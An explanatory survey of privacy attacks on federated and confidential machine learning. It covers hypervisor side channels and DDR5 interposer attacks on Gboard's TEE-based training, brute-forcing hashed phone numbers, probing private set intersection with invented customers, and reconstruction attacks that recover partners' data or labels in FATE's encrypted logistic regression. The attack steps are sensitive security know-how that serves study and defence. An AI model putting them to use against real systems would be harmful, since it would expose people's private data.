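Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, measured how much it reveals about the program Gboard uses to discover new words. Most of them work at Google. The program counts how many phones report each word, adds noise to the counts, and releases the words whose noisy count is above a threshold. Their test used web addresses in place of words:

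1. The attacker submits 99 fake reports of "normal.com".
2. The target's phone reports either "normal.com" or "embarrassing.com".
3. If it reports "embarrassing.com", the program's list has two entries instead of one, so the loop that adds the noise runs once more.
4. The hypervisor sees the extra memory accesses.

In a simplified copy of the program, an attack model always distinguished the two cases. The full program's memory accesses differed in the same way. In a harder test, the target had visited one of 1,000 popular sites, 301 of which had addresses that might hint at a country or language. The attacker could always tell whether the site was one of the 301. Identifying which one was harder, but the attack still got 44% of the way from the best blind guess to certainty. The noise in the released counts does not prevent the attack, because the attacker does not need to see them.

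The researchers then added a random number of dummy entries to the list, about 200 on average at a strict setting. This hid the length of the loop but not which pages the program used while counting, and an attack based on those pages still succeeded.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, which Google or someone who has broken into its servers could have. The attacker must also insert fake reports and steer the target's report to a machine under observation. Routing uploads through an independent company that hides the senders would make that steering difficult, unless the company cooperated with the attacker. But publishing the software helps the attacker, who can practise on the exact program beforehand.

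Zhang and colleagues did not attack model training, but a program that trains a next-word model could in principle reveal typed words through the embedding rows it looks up. How much it leaks in practice depends on how Google wrote the program.

In their other experiment, they wrote a malicious function for a different Google service that leaked its input through memory. To send a byte with the value 65, the function writes to block 65 of a 256-block page, and the hypervisor can detect which encrypted block has changed. The function sent 497 kilobits per second this way without errors. Gboard's training program can load private routines, so someone who could supply a hostile one might try the same, and a reviewer of the public program would not see it.

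The affected software projects acknowledged the problem and told the researchers that they were working on stronger protection. The chip makers leave it to application developers to deal with page and cache leaks. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of what a host can observe of programs running under Intel's TDX, reports similar weaknesses in Intel's hardware.

### Attaching a device to the memory

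Another attack, TEE.fail, targets the encryption itself. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed it in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and the memory to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000.

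The recorded data is encrypted, but under SEV-SNP the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. If a program handles values from a small set, the attacker can work out which block stands for which value and so recover cryptographic keys as the program uses them.

The researchers extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. AMD had already introduced a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but a device on the memory connection bypasses it. In some cases, they obtained attestation signing keys from fully updated machines.

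An attacker with a stolen attestation key could undermine Google's system by running the training program outside any TEE and signing a statement that it was inside one. The key service would have no obvious way to detect this and would release the decryption keys. The policy that Daly and colleagues print lists software hashes and minimum firmware versions but no individual machines, so the key from one genuine chip might be enough. An attacker who read the key service's memory could do more damage, because it holds the keys for all uploads. The public log would show nothing unusual in either case.

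Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used a device between the processor and memory. They broke SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), those attacks apply only to its third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory, and the TEE.fail attack extends the method to later processors with DDR5.

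AMD and Intel both responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation, and Intel left its position unchanged. This is a reasonable answer for a company that rents servers in a data centre it trusts, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to protect users from the company that owns the data centre.

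Daly and colleagues claim that the engineers who run a training program can't read the uploads, even if they are untrustworthy. The physical attacks don't contradict this, since those engineers may never go near the machines, but the attacks do show that the guarantee is much weaker against Google as a whole. An insider would still need access to the right server, the equipment and enough time to use it unnoticed. In the earlier system, an insider could have read an unprotected update just by changing the server's software with the approval of a few colleagues.

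An attacker may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the seed of their attestation key. An attacker with that seed could make a compromised machine appear up to date, which would get around the minimum version requirement in Google's policy. Daly and colleagues don't say which processor generations Google uses.

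There is no evidence that anyone has used these methods against Gboard. Even so, in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Google cryptographers Gascón and Raykova (2026) advise against relying on TEEs alone, because they expect researchers to keep finding new side channels and want data to stay protected when a TEE fails. They combine TEEs with a one-message protocol that resembles Willow, in which small committees of phones help unlock only the noisy total. No server holds an individual's data in readable form, even inside a TEE. Google plans to use this design to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

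Gboard's new training system has no such second layer. Gascón and Raykova's protocol produces sums, but training on uploaded text requires a program that can read the text. Google could use the protocol to add up encrypted updates, but then phones would again have to calculate the updates.

### Whether this is still federated learning

A definition of federated learning that Google researchers helped write in 2019 requires that each client's "raw data is stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". The 2026 system doesn't meet this definition. It encrypts the training data of millions of people, but still collects it in one company's storage and trains on it there.

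In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that replaces this requirement with another, that clients control what happens to their data. They argue that the purpose of federated learning was always to keep information about individuals from the provider, and that encryption and TEEs can now enforce this wherever the computation runs. In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced the new Gboard system as federated learning.

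Their argument has some merit, because updates can reveal typed words and most Gboard models did not use secure aggregation. A Google server with ordinary access to those updates could have learned more from them than it can now learn from encrypted uploads. Whether the new system is safer depends on which failure seems more likely.

| Design | What a phone uploads | What the TEE does | What a broken TEE exposes |
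|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, earlier system | Update | Not used | Not applicable; the server could read updates unless it used secure aggregation |
| Meta's Papaya | Update | Adds up updates | Individual updates |
| Takagi and Hasegawa's proposal | Update | Adds up updates and adds noise | Individual updates |
| Gboard, 2026 system | Training data | Runs the whole training | The training data |

Papaya, which Meta described in 2022, meets the older definition of federated learning. Each phone calculates an update at its own pace and sends it to an SGX TEE, which combines it with others. Because Meta's servers don't have to wait for a whole group of phones to finish a round, Papaya avoids some of the delays that Google had. An attacker who broke Google's TEEs would get the text itself, while one who broke Papaya's would get updates and have to reconstruct the text from them, with gaps and errors.

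Critics of TEEs in other products make a similar distinction. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) discuss AI features in encrypted messaging apps, where TEEs have to match the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption. Google calls its new guarantees "provable" and "verifiable". The differential privacy part does rest on a proof, but the claim that nobody sees the data before the noise is added depends on hardware.

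The name "federated learning" matters most because it affects what people think they have agreed to. Anyone who takes it to mean that data stays on the phone would be wrong about Gboard today. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the label was never enough to describe a system's privacy. It also sets goals beyond the new definition, including a readable summary of every computation that uses a person's data and a choice about each kind of use. The 2026 paper describes a public log of Python programs and an opt-out setting.

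## Record matching: finding shared customers, and what the match discloses

Before a bank and a shop can train a vertical model, they have to find the customers they share and put those customers' records in the same order. Otherwise the bank might add the shop's score for Dora to its own score for Ben. Companies usually match on something both collect, such as phone numbers or email addresses, but neither wants to show the other its full customer list.

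### Why hashing phone numbers does not hide them

Exchanging hashes of phone numbers is a simple but imperfect way to find shared customers. These hashes are like the fingerprints that identify programs in remote attestation. A phone number always gives the same hash, so the companies can compare hashes, and nobody can calculate the number directly from its hash.

Anyone who receives a list of hashed phone numbers can hash every possible number and see which results are in the list. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues estimated in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* that there are 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide, after removing those that Google's validation software or WhatsApp's registration check rejects. With one consumer graphics card, they hashed all of them using SHA-256, a standard hash function, and compared the results with a million target hashes in about five minutes.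 The US has only 506 million possible mobile numbers.

Companies can add a secret string, called a salt, to each number before hashing it. This stops outsiders, but not the partner, who needs the same salt for the lists to match.

Email addresses are harder to guess, but a company with many users can hash the addresses it already has and look for matches. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies in 2024 not to claim that hashing makes personal information anonymous. Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn't Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024), a blog post about the warning, cites the case of BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook hashed email addresses. Facebook allegedly recovered the addresses, learned who was seeking counselling and used this information to target adverts.

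### Matching with two secret keys

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the records they share without showing each other the rest. One common method uses the same mathematics as the Diffie–Hellman exchange that creates masks in secure aggregation.

Suppose the bank's list contains Ana, Ben and Eva, and the shop's contains Ana, Ben and Finn. Both companies first hash the phone numbers with the same public rule, which gives 6 for Ana, 18 for Ben, 9 for Eva and 17 for Finn.

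1. The bank picks a secret number, 3. It raises each hash to the power of 3, divides by 47 and sends the shop the remainders: 28, 4 and 24.
2. The shop picks a secret number, 5, does the same with its own list and sends 21, 27 and 34.
3. Each company raises the numbers it received to its own secret power, again keeping the remainders, and returns the results in the same order.
4. Both companies compare the two lists, which now carry both masks.

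| Customer | Hash | Bank's mask only | Shop's mask only | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 28 | 21 | 2 |
| Ben | 18 | 4 | 27 | 37 |
| Eva (bank only) | 9 | 24 | – | 25 |
| Finn (shop only) | 17 | – | 34 | 12 |

Applying the two powers in either order gives the same result, so a shared customer ends up with the same number on both lists. The bank finds 2 and 37 on both and knows that they belong to Ana and Ben. It also sees a 12, but can't tell whose it is.

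The shop can still calculate that Eva's phone number hashes to 9, but it would need the bank's secret key, 3, to find out whether the bank's 24 came from 9. A real key is far too long to guess.

Elliptic-curve PSI follows the same steps but uses points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers, which allows much shorter keys. *PSI based on ECDH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a technical draft from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, describes how to run it with standard curves. In the version described in SecretFlow's *Private Set Intersection(PSI)*, only one party makes the comparison, so the other learns the result only if that party shares it.

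### Matching with blind signatures

Another method uses RSA, an older encryption scheme. The blog Prodesse Quam Conspici (2018) explains a version that De Cristofaro and Tsudik published in 2010. In this version, only one company, say the shop, has a secret key, and it uses that key to sign the bank's customer IDs without seeing them.

In a toy version, the shop's secret power is 3 and its public power is 7. With remainders after dividing by 33, raising a number to one power undoes raising it to the other. Suppose Ana's phone number hashes to 20:

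1. The bank picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 20 by 2⁷. It sends the remainder, 19.
2. The shop raises 19 to its secret power of 3 and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The bank divides by its random number and gets 14.

This 14 is the remainder of 20³, so the bank now has the shop's signature for Ana. The shop saw only 19 and can't learn anything from it without the random number. The shop also signs its own customers' phone numbers, hashes the signatures and sends the hashes to the bank. The bank hashes its 14 and finds Ana in the shop's list. The bank can't test other phone numbers without asking the shop to sign them.

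### What FATE and Fedlearner offer

The current generation of FATE uses elliptic-curve PSI, according to FATE's *PSI*. Its curve, Curve25519, has 256-bit keys and 128-bit security, so an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to break it.

FATE's *Intersection* describes the four methods that older versions offered: RSA, Diffie–Hellman, elliptic-curve and "raw". In raw matching, one company sends all its identifiers to the other, and hashing them is optional and off by default. This is not private set intersection (PSI), but it was the default in FATE's documentation for a development version of release 1.5 before RSA replaced it.

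The RSA method also needs care because its default 1,024-bit key is short by current standards. A bank that worked out the shop's secret key from the public one could sign every possible phone number itself and compare the results with the shop's list, which would make the hash-guessing attack possible again. Companies still running the older software should check both settings.

Fedlearner's documentation covers matching in much less detail, and its GitHub README gives no method. CCZoo's guide, *Vertical Federated Learning*, describes only the advertising case, in which the platform and the shop each store an `example_id` while the advert is running. Before training, they use these IDs to match the platform's data to the shop's labels. A company that wants to match ordinary customer lists would have to look for a PSI routine in Fedlearner's source code or supply its own.

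No one can recover a phone number from an event ID by guessing. Matching event IDs also discloses less than matching two customer lists, because the platform already knows that it showed the advert and the shop can see where a visitor came from. The companies still have to choose carefully which events to match. If the shop listed only the events that ended in a sale, the platform would learn the labels from the list.

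### What the overlap discloses

*A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) points out that PSI hides the identifiers outside the overlap but reveals those inside it. In the example, the bank learns that Ana and Ben use the shop, but not who the shop's other customers are. It also learns that Eva doesn't use the shop, because she is a bank customer who isn't in the overlap.

Disclosing which customers are shared may not matter much if a bank's partner is a large online shop. But if the partner is a lender, the bank learns which of its customers have borrowed elsewhere and could lower their credit limits before any model is trained. If the partner is a clinic, the list of shared customers is health information.

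The overlap itself also has commercial value. Slides presented at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describe banks using PSI with e-commerce platforms to find customers to target with card promotions. A bank's marketing department would want the same list that the bank needs for a joint credit model.

With several partners, the active party learns more than training requires. In older versions of FATE, the active party first finds its overlap with each passive party separately, then finds the customers they all share. A bank training with a shop and a lender would learn which of its customers use the lender, including those who never visit the shop and so are not in the training data.

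FATE's older versions let companies keep the result from the other side or output only the number of shared customers. These options suit a company deciding whether a joint project is worthwhile, but not ordinary vertical training, where the passive party has to calculate something for each shared customer and therefore needs to know which records to use. Splitting the RSA work between the companies for speed also undermines the option to hide the result, because the passive party then always learns who roughly half of the shared customers are.

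### ByteDance's proposal: train on everybody

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, propose a way to keep the overlap secret from both companies in two-party training like ByteDance's. The companies train on everyone on either list and fill in the missing data with made-up values.

The bank and the shop first need a shared code for each person. The protocol resembles the two-key matching above, but each company uses three secret numbers and shuffles the lists before passing them on, so that neither can trace a code back to the other's customer. At the end, both companies have the same four codes for Ana, Ben, Eva and Finn. The bank knows which codes belong to its own three customers, but not which of those customers the shop also has.

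In each training step, the companies agree on a batch of codes and each supplies data for all of them.

| Record | Shop supplies | Bank supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Real features | Real label |
| Eva | Features copied from a random shop customer | Real label |
| Finn | Real features | The label "not overdue" |

The made-up data must look real, or the other company could pick it out. Sun and colleagues tested this with an attack that looks for unusual records, and measured its success by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Random numbers in place of features were easy to spot, with an AUC of about 0.98. Copied features reduced this to 0.51. For labels, always choosing the more common outcome gave 0.58, so the other company could still do somewhat better than guessing. Choosing labels at random from the model's own predictions gave 0.51 but made the model less accurate.

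Every made-up label is "not overdue", so any record that the shop can identify as overdue must belong to a real bank customer. Hiding the overlap therefore depends on hiding the labels, which error signals in split neural networks can expose.

The loss in accuracy depends on how much data the companies have to make up. Sun and colleagues simulated the method on about 45 million advertising records from the company Criteo and compared it with training only on records that were real on both sides, which is what ordinary PSI would provide.

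| Share of records each company makes up | Records that are real on both sides | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | −0.08% |
| 25% | 56% | −0.41% |
| 50% | 25% | −1.26% |
| 75% | 6% | −3.08% |
| 95% | 0.25% | −5.12% |

A loss of 1% is substantial in advertising, where companies compete over small improvements, but it may be acceptable to a hospital that could not otherwise take part. The method works best when one outcome is much more common than the other, as with clicks, fraud or overdue loans. Sun and colleagues leave balanced labels to future work.

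Training also takes longer, because the union can be far larger than the overlap. If a bank has 10 million customers, a shop has 100 million and they share 5 million, the union has 105 million people, 21 times as many as the overlap. The larger company can leave out some of its records to save time. The companies can compare the sizes of the union and the overlap before deciding whether the method is worth using.

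There is no evidence that ByteDance has deployed training on the union. Sun and colleagues report only simulations on two public advertising datasets. Three years later, Hong and colleagues described ByteDance's Jeddak platform as using ordinary PSI, in which the receiving party gets the list of shared records, and didn't mention training on the union. They reported that Jeddak was used in finance and health care, the sectors that Sun and colleagues had singled out as unable to disclose who their customers are.

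### Probing with invented customers

None of these protocols checks whether the people on a company's list are really its customers. If the shop wants to know whether Eva banks with its partner, it can add her phone number to its own list, even though she has never bought anything. The matching then works as designed, and the shop learns whether Eva is a customer of the bank.

Even PSI that is secure against malicious parties does not solve this, because it stops them from cheating in the calculation but doesn't check that the people on their lists are real customers. Hagen and colleagues make the same point about messaging apps, where PSI can't stop someone from looking up invented contacts. With a single laptop and a few weeks, they checked 10% of all US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and 100% on Signal.

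PSI makes guessing more visible. With plain hashes, the shop could test every number on its own computer in minutes without the bank knowing. With PSI, each guess takes up a place in the list the shop submits, and the bank can see how long that list is. The bank would have reason to be suspicious if a shop with 9 million customers submitted 500 million records.

But a list of 10 million probably wouldn't seem suspicious, and the shop could include a million guesses in it, enough to check every name on a list of bad debtors. Jeddak matches millions of records in minutes, so computing time is no obstacle. If the companies repeat the matching every month, the shop can try a million new numbers each time.

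Reporting only the count of shared customers is not safe either. If the shop submits Eva's number and fills the rest of the list with numbers that belong to nobody, a count of one means Eva is a customer. The same trick works against Sun and colleagues' protocol, which hides the members of the overlap but not its size. Its security proof covers only honest-but-curious parties.

One cryptographic remedy would be for an authority that both companies trust, such as a phone operator, to sign each identifier once the customer has confirmed it. The matching would then accept only signed identifiers. FATE's matching documentation describes no such check. Adding one would also let the authority learn who deals with whom.

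### What keys can enforce and what contracts must

| Danger | Control | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The partner identifies customers it doesn't share | Secret keys in PSI | Cryptographic |
| The partner learns who is in the overlap | Training on the union | Cryptographic, but unproven in practice |
| The partner submits invented identifiers | Limits on list length and number of runs; audits | Contractual, though software can enforce the limits |
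| The partner keeps the overlap or uses it for marketing | Limits on purpose and a duty to delete | Contractual |

Hagen and colleagues recommend strict limits on how many numbers a user can look up, and companies can limit each other's lookups in the same way. They can also audit the overlap. The bank could pick a hundred shared customers at random and ask the shop to show an independent auditor that each one has bought something. If 10% of the overlap were invented, the audit would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of missing every false entry. A shop that probed for only a few people would probably not be caught.

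In its *Optional Extension* guidance, GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, tells organisations to match only on identifiers approved for that purpose, to use as few as possible and to avoid keeping them in raw form. These are rules for people to follow, and a company must inspect its partner's records to confirm that they are followed.

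## Homomorphic encryption: logistic regression between two companies in FATE

Once the bank and the shop have put their shared customers in the same order, they can start training. Logistic regression is the simplest model they can train together. The prediction errors would reveal to the shop who is behind on a loan, so FATE keeps the errors encrypted while the companies calculate with them.

### Adding 3 and 4 under encryption

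FATE uses Paillier encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt numbers and add encrypted numbers, but only the holder of the private key can read the result.

The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. In a toy version, the primes are 5 and 7, so n = 35 and n² = 1,225. To encrypt a number m, the sender picks a random number r and calculates

c = gᵐ × rⁿ, keeping the remainder after dividing by n²

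This is the formula in Intel's *Accelerating Secure Compute for the FATE Framework* (2022). A common choice for g is n + 1, which is 36 here.

1. Encrypting 3 with r = 2 gives 36³ × 2³⁵, which leaves a remainder of 683.
2. Encrypting 4 with r = 3 gives 36⁴ × 3³⁵, which leaves 1,062.
3. Anyone can now multiply 683 by 1,062. The remainder is 146.
4. The holder of the private key, which consists of the numbers 12 and 3, raises 146 to the power of 12 and gets a remainder of 491. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 14. Multiplying by 3 gives 42, and the remainder after dividing by 35 is 7.

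The addition works because 36³ × 36⁴ = 36⁷, and decryption removes the random part. Raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the number inside by that power. For example, 683 encrypts 3, and 683² leaves 989, which decrypts to 6. Paillier can't multiply two encrypted numbers together.

A label has only two possible values, so without the random r, the shop could encrypt both values itself and see which one matched. Changing r from 2 to 3 changes the encryption of the number 3 from 683 to 642.

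Anyone who can factor 35 into 5 and 7 can calculate the private key. Real keys use an n of about 617 digits (2,048 bits), which nobody is known to be able to factor.

### An error formula that needs only addition

Let z be a customer's total score, and let y be 1 if the loan is overdue and 0 if it isn't. Logistic regression predicts the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The usual measure of how badly the model fits a customer is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to z is p − y, the error. To get the gradient for a parameter, a company multiplies each customer's error by that parameter's feature and averages the results.

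Paillier can't calculate the exponential in p. But at z = 0, p equals 1/2 and rises with a slope of 1/4, so near zero

p − y ≈ 1/2 + z/4 − y

Since z is the bank's score plus the shop's score, this expression splits into two parts. The bank can calculate 1/2 + (bank's score)/4 − y, and the shop can calculate (shop's score)/4.

The approximation is less accurate for large scores than for small ones. For z = 0.4 it gives a probability of 0.600 instead of 0.599, but for z = 3 it gives 1.25 instead of 0.95. The error seems to do little harm in practice. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data* (2017), which introduced the protocol behind FATE's version, found that training with the approximation converged at a similar rate to training with the exact formula and gave comparable accuracy. Some later systems avoid the approximation, such as *EVA-S2PLoR* (2025), a protocol for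 two companies that calculates the function exactly.

### One training step

The next table uses the parameters from the earlier example, −0.2 per thousand of income for the bank and +0.3 per returned order for the shop.

| Customer | Bank's score | Shop's score | Overdue (y) | Approximate error | Error × returned orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.60 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.425 | +0.425 |
| Ben | −0.44 | +1.80 | 1 | −0.160 | −0.960 |
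| Chen | −0.82 | 0 | 0 | +0.295 | 0 |
| Dora | −0.50 | +0.90 | 0 | +0.600 | +1.800 |

Ben, the only customer with an overdue loan, is also the only one with a negative error. As long as total scores stay between −2 and 2, the sign of the error reveals the label, so the shop must not see the errors.

A third party, the coordinator (FATE's "arbiter"), holds the private key. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, describe the training step as follows:

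1. The coordinator creates the two keys and sends the public key to both companies.
2. The bank encrypts its part of each error and sends it to the shop. For Dora, this is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. (The companies first scale fractions up to whole numbers.)
3. The shop adds its own part, 0.225 for Dora, without decrypting anything. It now has an encrypted 0.6 and sends a copy to the bank.
4. Each company multiplies the encrypted errors by its own features, adds up the results and sends the encrypted total to the coordinator.
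5. The coordinator decrypts both totals. After averaging, the gradients are 0.908 for the bank and 0.316 for the shop. It returns each gradient to the company it belongs to.

With a step size of 0.1, the bank's parameter moves to −0.291 and the shop's to 0.268. Dora's total score falls from 0.40 to 0.08, so the model is close to classifying Dora correctly.

| Party | Sees in plain form | Sees only encrypted |
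|---|---|---|
| Bank (active party) | Its incomes, labels, parameter and gradient | The complete errors |
| Shop (passive party) | Its order data, parameter and gradient | The bank's part of the errors; the complete errors |
| Coordinator | Both gradients | Nothing further |

### What FATE promises

According to Liu and colleagues, FATE defines vertical training as secure if each honest-but-curious party learns only its own model parameters and gradients.

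The two companies in the example fit this definition, but the coordinator doesn't, because it sees both gradients. By adding them up over a training run, it can track every change to both companies' parameters, and if it knows the starting values, it can work out the model. According to FATE's documentation, when training involves several passive parties, the coordinator decides when to stop because it can obtain the complete model weights.

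The definition also doesn't cover what a company can calculate from its own gradients, or what happens if a company and the coordinator share what they see. Researchers have built attacks that exploit each of these gaps.

### The reverse multiplication attack

In Weng and colleagues' attack, the active party colludes with the coordinator to recover the passive party's data. Both follow the protocol during training, so the passive party does not notice the attack.

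Suppose the bank has the coordinator's private key. In step 3 it received an encrypted 0.6 for Dora. It decrypts this number, subtracts its own 0.375 and multiplies the remaining 0.225 by four to get the shop's score of 0.9. After the parameters change, the bank repeats the calculation and gets 0.805. The coordinator also knows that the shop's parameter fell by 0.0316. Dora's score fell by three times as much, so Dora returned three orders.

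If the shop has more features, the bank needs more equations. Suppose the shop also uses the number of complaints. During one pass over the data, its parameters for returns and complaints change by −0.03 and +0.01, and Dora's score falls by 0.07. During the next pass, they change by −0.02 and −0.01, and the score falls by 0.08. With r returns and c complaints,

−0.03r + 0.01c = −0.07
−0.02r − 0.01c = −0.08

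Adding the two equations gives r = 3, and then c = 2. With ten features, the bank needs ten such equations for each customer, and it gets a new one on every training pass.

The equations also have to be independent. If the parameters had moved by −0.03 and +0.01 both times, the second equation would have repeated the first. Weng and colleagues therefore measured how many independent equations the attacker had after 100 passes, using FATE's default implementation and three public datasets.

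| Dataset | Records | Features, active party | Features, passive party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 30,000 | 13 | 10 | All of the passive party's data, with batches of fewer than 500 |
| Vehicle | 946 | 9 | 9 | All of the passive party's data, with batches of fewer than 500 |
| Breast | 699 | 10 | 20 | Failed |

A batch is the group of customers the companies use in one training step. Smaller batches gave the attacker more independent equations and hardly changed the model's accuracy. The learning rate (the step size) also affected the attack, but the paper contradicts itself on how. It says that smaller rates help the attack, yet reports that the attack had enough equations on Credit and Vehicle at rates above 0.02. Weng and colleagues suspect that the attack failed on Breast because the dataset has many features and few records. The passive party also had 20 features there,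 twice as many as in Credit, so the attacker needed more equations.

Encryption doesn't stop this attack because the attacker is the coordinator, which has the key, so a stronger key wouldn't help. Paillier protects the shop's scores from everyone else, but the coordinator has to decrypt the gradients in every step for training to work.

The security of the protocol therefore depends on who runs the coordinator. According to Weng and colleagues, one of the participants usually runs it for convenience, and they give the example of a financial institution working with an e-commerce company. If the bank runs the coordinator, it doesn't need anyone else to collude. The coordinator could run inside a trusted execution environment, but the companies would then have to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it, as the attacks on Gboard's hardware showed.

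Weng and colleagues also attacked FATE's tree training, where there is no coordinator.

### Attacks without the coordinator's help

The bank can learn something even if the coordinator is honest, because it sees its own gradient at every step. *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses these gradients.

Suppose a batch contains only Ben and Dora, and the bank has a second feature, the number of accounts, whose parameter is still zero. Ben has one account and Dora has two. Before averaging, the bank's two gradients are 1.148 for income and 1.04 for accounts. If b and d are the errors for Ben and Dora,

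2.2b + 2.5d = 1.148
1b + 2d = 1.04

The solution is b = −0.16 and d = 0.6, which are the exact errors the encryption was supposed to hide. The bank can then calculate the shop's score for each customer, as in the collusion attack.

This attack works whenever the bank has at least as many features as there are customers in the batch. A bank with too few features can add columns of random numbers. In Li and colleagues' tests, these fake features barely affected the model's training, so the shop would be unlikely to notice them. Li and colleagues call this attacker honest-but-curious, although a company that adds fake features to expose its partner's data is arguably no longer honest.

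To recover the features from the scores, the bank combines equations from successive training steps with the shop's parameters, which it can obtain when the companies start using the model. Li and colleagues prove that if the shop has n features, the bank must also know (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of the shop's data values in advance. A shop with one or two features is therefore completely exposed. In a test on FATE where the victim had three features and the batch had 27 records, the attacker needed to know 1 of 81 values. With 16 features and 17 records, it needed 105 of 272, which few attackers would have.

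The shop can use the same calculation to find out the bank's labels. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, show that if the parameters start close to zero, all scores are too, so every error is about +0.5 or −0.5. A shop with enough features for the size of the batch can solve for the errors and tell from their signs who is overdue. The attack requires no prior knowledge of the data or help from the coordinator. A company willing to break the protocol can also create extra encrypted values, which makes the attack work on larger batches.

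Large batches are the obvious defence. A bank with 1,000 features can solve a batch of 1,000 customers but not one of 10,000, unless it adds 9,000 fake columns, which would slow training and might look odd. FATE's release notes also list masked batches and batch shuffling for the coordinator-based protocol from version 1.7.2. Shuffling makes it harder to compare the same batch over several passes, but it can't stop a company from solving a single small batch.

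Hu and colleagues propose adding noise to the exchanged values to guarantee differential privacy. They conclude that vertical systems relying only on homomorphic encryption may have serious privacy risks. Their reasoning applies beyond FATE to any protocol that gives a company its own gradient unencrypted.

### Training without a coordinator

FATE's other protocol, SSHE logistic regression, combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing to remove the coordinator and hide the gradients from both companies. FATE bases it on CAESAR, a method that Chen, Zhou and colleagues developed at Ant Group and described in *When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing* (2020). According to FATE's documentation, the code may differ from the paper.

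In CAESAR, neither company knows its own parameters during training. The shop splits its starting parameter of 0.3 into two random-looking shares, say 7.1 and −6.8, keeps the 7.1 and gives the −6.8 to the bank. The bank splits its own parameter in the same way. Each company also has its own Paillier key pair. To calculate the shop's score for Dora, who returned three orders:

1. The shop multiplies its own share by 3 and gets 21.3.
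2. The bank encrypts its share of −6.8 with its own key and sends it to the shop.
3. The shop multiplies the encrypted share by 3, which gives an encrypted −20.4. It subtracts a random number, say 5, and returns the result.
4. The bank decrypts −25.4. The shop adds the 5 to its 21.3 and has 26.3.

The two results add up to the correct score, 0.9, but neither company knows it. (Real shares are whole numbers that wrap around, like the masks in secure aggregation, so a share alone reveals nothing.) The companies compute the errors and gradients in the same way, and update their shares of the parameters without combining them. After the last step, they exchange the shares each needs to reconstruct its own final parameters.

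This removes what the attacks above depend on. No party holds a key that decrypts both companies' values, and the bank never sees its own gradient, so it has no equations to solve during training. But Chen and colleagues prove security only against honest-but-curious parties, and the protocol can't detect invented features.

FATE version 2 still offers both protocols, but its documentation states that the coordinator-based one is less secure and advises companies to use SSHE "if possible". According to the documentation for version 1.11, SSHE supported only one passive party in that version, so a bank with two partners had to use a coordinator.

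Nothing has replaced either protocol. FATE's latest release, version 2.2.0 from July 2024, lists only upgrades to Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch, according to SourceForge (2024). In November 2026, the software directory Enterprise DNA counted 724 days since the last change to the code. Anyone who finds a new weakness in either protocol may have to fix it without help from WeBank.

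### What encryption costs

In 2021, Liu and colleagues published a comparison of how long one iteration of logistic regression training takes in FATE and in scikit-learn, a standard Python library that trains on unencrypted data in one place.

| Customers | Features per company | scikit-learn | FATE, one machine | FATE, distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 and 20 | 0.3 s | 128 s | 67 s |
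| 400,000 | 1,000 each | 20 s | 4,420 s | 1,252 s |
| 10 million | 100 each | 28 s | 12,754 s | 2,267 s |

For 400,000 customers, the distributed version took about 63 times as long as scikit-learn. Ten iterations would take three and a half hours instead of about three minutes. That is usable for a credit model that a bank retrains every few months, but trying out many versions of a model would take a long time.

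Later work has made the encryption faster. In a September 2021 test, Intel and WeBank used newer processor instructions to speed up the main calculation in Paillier by 4.7 times for 2,048-bit numbers. *FLASH* (2023) connected FATE to a specialised chip and made realistic applications up to 6.8 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, or twice as fast as on a graphics card. If the whole gain applied to the 400,000-customer example, an iteration would still take about three minutes.

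The coordinator-free method also has drawbacks, mostly in communication. On a dataset of about a million transactions with 100,000 features, CAESAR took 7.72 hours for one pass over the data on a slow, 10-megabit-per-second connection. SecureML, an earlier system based on secret sharing alone, needed 1,005 hours because most features in such data are zero, and secret sharing turns every zero into a random number that the companies have to send. CAESAR leaves the features where they are and shares only the parameters and results.

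Chen and colleagues' measurements also show why companies accept such overhead. Ant Group trained a fraud model with a merchant's data added to its own. With the alert threshold set so that 90% of alerts were correct, the model caught 36% of risky transactions, compared with 26% using Ant's data alone. These results come from Ant's own software, not from FATE.

### BatchCrypt: packing many numbers into one

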